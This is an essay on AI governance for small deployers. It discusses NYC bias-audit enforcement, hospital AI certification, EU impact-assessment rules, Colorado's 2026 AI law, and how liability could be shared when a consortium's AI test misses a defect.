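The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, this means the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important one, or overrides the others. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer whose recruiters give the software's score and the interview equal weight may well conclude that the law doesn't apply.

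When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. The study calls this "null compliance". It is less informative than a blank box on a form, which would at least show that somebody had a question to answer.

The study also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, or the published audits may not be typical, because an employer with an embarrassing result has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

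Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

The Joint Commission could compare the AI policies that hospitals submit for certification, much as researchers did with the GovAI Coalition's vendor fact sheets. It could count how many still contain the playbooks' sample wording, how many name a real person who can switch a tool off, and how many leave the name blank. The counts would help surveyors decide where to ask more questions.

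### What the State Comptroller found

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

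Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm advises employers on bias audits, so it would benefit from tougher enforcement. The 17 violations are also only potential, and the department might have had an answer to some of them. Still, the gap between one and 17 is large enough to suggest that the department was not reading the reports very carefully.

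The 32 companies came from published research on employers that had posted audits, so they were probably among the more conscientious. The department mostly waited for complaints about other employers.

Complaints were a poor way to find violations. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may also not know that software scored them, particularly if the employer never posted a notice. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would be unlikely to see any through this complaints system.

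The department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of an eleventh. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies repeat their audits each year, and consult technical experts. It also promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, and a demonstration should reveal more than a summary of an audit.

It refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some. It blamed limited resources, which is believable. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that has posted nothing has little reason to fear them if nobody looks for violations.

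Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using automated hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. This may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it may also have left their applications to overworked managers whose biases no one audits. To find out whether hiring became fairer, someone would have to compare whom these employers hired before and after they dropped the tools.

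### Documents, repairs and harm

The Dutch universities' assessment of Microsoft Copilot is a useful comparison here, because it led to changes in the product.

| Scheme | Documents, members or certificates | Known change in a product or its use | Known effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's guidance and playbooks | 3,000 members; playbooks on eight subjects | None reported | None reported |
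| Joint Commission certification | One certified health network | None reported | None reported |
| New York's bias audits | 44 reports containing 116 audits by late 2024 | Some employers stopped using tools | None reported |
| Dutch assessment of Copilot | Three assessments | Microsoft was more open about data and added a filter | None reported |

So far, the evidence shows only that CHAI's guidance and the Joint Commission's certificate have produced documents and membership. They may have achieved more. Hackensack Meridian, for example, may have fixed several problems while preparing for its survey. Neither its announcement nor Klein's interview mentions any, but hospitals prefer to announce certificates rather than the faults they found while earning them.

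After its first 20 surveys, the Joint Commission could report, without naming anyone, how many hospitals had a tool that nobody had tested, how many changed or withdrew a tool because of the survey, and how many failed. If every applicant passes and none has to change anything, either only the best hospitals are applying or the survey is too easy.

Evidence about harm will take longer to gather. Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to mistakes involving AI. Hospitals can now send it the confidential reports that the Joint Commission's guidance recommends. These reports could warn small clinics about rare faults, but it will be hard to tell from them whether certification works, because hospitals that look harder for errors will report more of them.

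Radiology will soon offer another chance to collect better evidence. The American College of Radiology is launching an accreditation programme that will assess how imaging facilities choose, use and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The pilot is large enough to show whether assessors find untested tools and whether the sites test or remove them within six months, but too small to show a fall in missed cancers.

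## Who is responsible when shared assurance fails?

If a consortium's test misses a fault, the fault can harm a patient, pupil or job applicant at any organisation that relied on the test. European law lets deployers share much of the assessment work, but each one remains responsible for how it uses the product. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require deployers to assess their AI.

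### One assessment for several organisations

The duty to carry out a DPIA comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 35(1) lets one assessment cover a set of similar operations that present similar high risks. Recital 92, in the law's explanatory introduction, adds that a broader assessment can be reasonable and economical when several organisations plan to introduce a common application across a sector. The Dutch assessment of Microsoft Copilot fits that description well.

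The *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of European privacy regulators, give the example of several municipal authorities that are each setting up a similar camera system. The authorities could carry out a single DPIA, but they would have to justify using only one and put its safeguards into practice. Under the guidelines, a buyer can also draw on a vendor's assessment of a product, but still has to assess its own use of it.

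The difficulty is deciding which deployments count as similar. Two towns might buy the same camera and keep the footage for the same number of days. If one points it at a car park and the other at the door of an addiction clinic, the second town has a risk that the shared assessment may not cover.

The EU's AI Act requires a second document, a fundamental rights impact assessment, for certain high-risk uses. For example, a public school would need one before using AI to decide which pupils to admit, but probably not before using AI to draft minutes. *Article 27*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

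Article 27(2) of the Act lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on earlier assessments or on one by the provider, the company that supplies the system. It does not define "similar cases" or specify whether the earlier assessment must be the deployer's own. A consortium that plans to write one assessment for 50 schools should therefore ask a regulator first.

Much of the required content is local anyway. The assessment has to describe:

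- the deployer's own processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect there
- the specific risks to those people
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

A vendor can help with the risks and the oversight instructions, but it doesn't know who answers complaints at a particular school. The deployer must also update the assessment when circumstances change and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. SpringLex (2024), another online copy of the Act, includes further duties that a consortium can't take over. For instance, a public authority must register its use of a high-risk system and not use one that is missing from the EU's database.

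None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and hiring, including those that need a rights assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

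The rules will apply to systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private college could therefore adopt an admissions tool in 2027 and never have to do the assessment, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. Its applicants would face the same risks as applicants to a college that bought the tool a year later.

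The Omnibus also lets a deployer refer to its DPIA in the rights assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire that allows this. Reusing text will save small deployers some typing, but a deployer could also copy an unchecked sentence from a vendor into a DPIA and from there into the rights assessment. A regulator who reads both documents may think they support each other.

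### Microsoft's fill-in assessment

Microsoft offers public bodies a "Build Your Own" data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for Copilot, broadly based on a sample form from the Irish data protection regulator. It includes long passages that few customers could write themselves, such as those describing which emails and files Copilot can draw on and what it stores about each user's prompts.

According to the introduction, customers "remain responsible" for meeting the legal requirements and have to adapt the text to how they have set up and use the product. Microsoft leaves the risk ratings blank, so customers must decide whether each harm is remote, possible or probable, and how severe it would be.

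However, Microsoft has already written much of the reasoning in the customer's voice. After describing the risk of a data breach, the sample text continues, "We have considered the above and are confident", and explains how Microsoft will help the customer meet its duty to report breaches. The customer's document can therefore contain a confident conclusion before anyone has rated the risk.

Some of the sample text describes work that the customer may never have done. The business continuity text states that "we" rank the organisation's functions by how critical they are, work out which depend on others and test plans for all of them. If a village school that has done none of this leaves the paragraph in, the head teacher will sign a record of an exercise that never took place. The form also refers repeatedly to "civil servant users", so it should be easy to spot a school that has copied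 the text without editing it.

Microsoft's interests also affect what the form emphasises. The section on who controls the data explains that customers can manage Copilot's access to the Bing search engine but, unlike the Dutch assessment, does not recommend blocking that access.

A blank form would be less useful, and Microsoft does tell customers to tailor the examples. A consortium could improve the form for its members by keeping Microsoft's description of the product and replacing the ready-made reassurances with questions about who last checked which staff can open pupils' files and what that person found. If Microsoft's description is wrong, a school may have a claim against Microsoft under its contract, but it still has to answer to its pupils and the regulator for its own use of Copilot.

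### Colorado removes its exemption for small deployers

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, but it never took effect. It would have given deployers a duty of care to avoid discrimination by high-risk AI. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, 2026) and the old law's carve-out for small businesses that deploy AI (Alston & Bird).

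The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and education. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

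A two-person letting agency that uses AI to score tenants will have to:

- tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice
- explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, including the part the tool played
- tell rejected applicants, if they ask, how to correct wrong personal data
- offer them a review by a person, as far as this is commercially reasonable
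- keep records for three years.

A national chain of letting agents has the same duties. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but exempt firms below certain thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue.

Health centres have fewer duties under the Colorado law, which exempts health care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA from most of these duties, except when they use AI in employment decisions. They still have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more detail if AI helps decide who gets financial assistance.

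A trade association could write the notices once for every letting agent in the state, but it could not do the human review as easily. The reviewer has to be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. In a two-person firm, the reviewer may well be the person who made the original decision or their only colleague.

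The law also gives small deployers some help getting information from vendors. A developer must describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and the categories of data used to train it, as far as it knows them. It must also notify deployers of important updates and tell them if it withholds information they need for their notices. These requirements resemble some of the questions on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, but under this law a vendor that refuses to answer may be breaking the law.

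However, the law does not require the tool to be tested. The letting agency could send every notice on time without knowing whether its software wrongly rejects good tenants. Complying with this law is no defence against a discrimination claim, so the agency still has a good reason to find out.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties, and until 2030 a violator will usually get 60 days to fix a fixable problem. The legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee, though the law covers firms of every size across the state.

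The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which wanted a grace period of at least a year and objected that the attorney general's statement is not binding. The objection is fair from a small firm's point of view, especially since the final rules were due only shortly before the law takes effect. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many violators failed to fix the problem in time, which should show whether the law has much effect.

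### One certificate for a group of farms

In organic farming, by contrast, small producers share the certificate as well as the paperwork. A farmer with two hectares of coffee may not earn enough to pay for an outside inspection every year. EU law lets a group of such farmers hold one organic certificate. The group's own inspectors visit the members, record violations and act on them. An outside body then checks this internal control system and re-inspects a sample of the farms.

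EU Regulation 2018/848, as adopted in 2018, limits which farms can join a group that shares an organic certificate. A farm generally qualifies if it has no more than five hectares, or if its organic sales are no more than €25,000 a year and its own certificate would cost over 2% of those sales. The group must be a legal entity whose members farm near one another and market their products jointly. Rules added in 2021 capped each group at 2,000 members and required outside inspectors to re-inspect at least 5% of them, and no fewer than ten farms, each year.

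The regulation justifies group certificates by the high cost of inspecting small farms one by one, so it makes sense to exclude farms that can afford their own certificates. The limits on the number of farms and the distance between them probably exist because inspectors in a huge, scattered group would struggle to know the farms, and one bad inspector could affect thousands of them.

The whole group loses its certificate if weaknesses in its internal controls compromise its organic products, for instance because its inspectors missed violations or did nothing about them. This rule is sensible because a group that catches a farmer spraying a banned pesticide, and keeps that crop out of its organic sales, has shown that its controls work. If the group lost its certificate over every violation it found, its inspectors would have a strong incentive to overlook violations.

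The re-inspections can help estimate what share of violations the internal inspectors catch, which the certificate doesn't show. Suppose outsiders re-inspect 50 of a group's 1,000 farms and find violations at ten, and the group's inspectors had recorded violations at four of those ten. The best estimate is that the inspectors catch 40% of violations. With only ten cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the outside body would need to combine results from several years or groups to narrow the range much.

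Fifty small clinics that use the same AI note-taker could copy this arrangement. The group's own reviewer would check a sample of notes from each clinic, and an outsider would recheck ten of the clinics. The arrangement would work less well for a group that uses several kinds of tool, because its members would struggle to check one another's work.

### A missed defect at 50 clinics

An example makes the three ways of assigning liability easier to compare. Suppose 50 clinics hire an assessor to test an AI note-taker. The assessor uses 200 recorded consultations, none with an interpreter, and so misses a defect that garbles drug doses in interpreted visits. The defect leads to $4,000 a month in corrections and compensation at each clinic for ten months, or $40,000 per clinic and $2 million in all.

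The assessor could have tested interpreted visits for another $50,000, or $1,000 per clinic. Suppose that test would certainly have found the defect, and that before the purchase there was a 10% chance that such a defect existed. The expected loss was then $200,000 for the group, or $4,000 per clinic, so the test would have been well worth its price.

If each clinic pays for the harm at its own site, no clinic has a reason to buy the extra test alone, because it would spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $4,000. The clinics have to agree to buy it together. Individual liability works better for local faults, such as a bad microphone, which a clinic can find and fix itself.

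If the assessor has to pay for everything, it should run the extra test, since $50,000 is much less than an expected bill of $200,000. But a small non-profit might have only $300,000 and can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $30,000, which is less than the cost of the test. The clinics could require it to carry $2 million of insurance. An insurer that might have to pay out that much has a good reason to ask which patients the assessor tested.

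If all the clinics share the total bill equally, each still pays $40,000, because the defect was the same everywhere. But sharing the bill changes what happens when somebody notices the defect. Suppose one clinic spots the garbled doses after two months. If it warns the other 49 and they all stop using the tool, they avoid eight months of harm, which would have cost $1,568,000 in total.

Under individual liability, the clinic that noticed the problem can stop using the tool and say nothing. Warning the others saves it no money, and a patient's lawyer might later use the warning as evidence of what the clinic knew. If the group shares the bill, the warning saves that clinic one-fiftieth of the total, or about $31,000. That should be enough reason to warn the others, unless the warning could make the group lose a certificate that is worth more to the clinic.

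Many staff would warn the others anyway, because they care about patients. But a group shouldn't make them act against their own clinic's interests to do so, and the best arrangement for one purpose may be poor for another:

| Who pays for harm | Reason to check honestly | Reason to report a fault | Reason to accept weak members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer, at its own site | Strong for local faults, weak for expensive shared tests | Weak, because the warning mostly helps others | Few costs, since other members don't pay for their mistakes |
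| The whole group | Strong if members can inspect one another, weaker if each leaves it to the rest | Fairly strong, unless a report endangers everyone's certificate | Weak, because every member shares the cost of their mistakes |
| The assessor | Strong, up to the amount it can pay | Mixed, because a warning limits the bill but admits a mistake | Weak, unless it can charge more for riskier sites |

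The last column matters a great deal for small organisations. A group with shared liability would prefer to turn away a health centre with unreliable Wi-Fi and no compliance director, but such centres need the group most. A consortium could admit them on probation, giving them help and an early inspection before they share the certificate.

Colorado's law comes closest to individual liability. In a discrimination case involving AI, a court divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to shift that liability to a small employer.

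These provisions do not mention assessors or consortia. If a consortium's faulty test persuades 50 employers to use a biased hiring tool, rejected applicants can bring claims against the employers and the developer. The employers might then try to recover money from the consortium under their contract or negligence law. Their success could depend on the contract's terms, so before the test begins they should settle what the assessor will test, how much it will pay if it does the work badly, and how quickly it must warn everyone if it discovers a mistake.

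For a consortium of clinics, a mixture would probably work best. Each clinic would pay for faults in its own setup, and an insured assessor would pay for carelessness in the shared test. The group would suspend a member for hiding a fault, but not for reporting one. The assessor in the example may not have been careless if the clinics had agreed to the 200 recordings and nobody had thought to ask for an interpreter.
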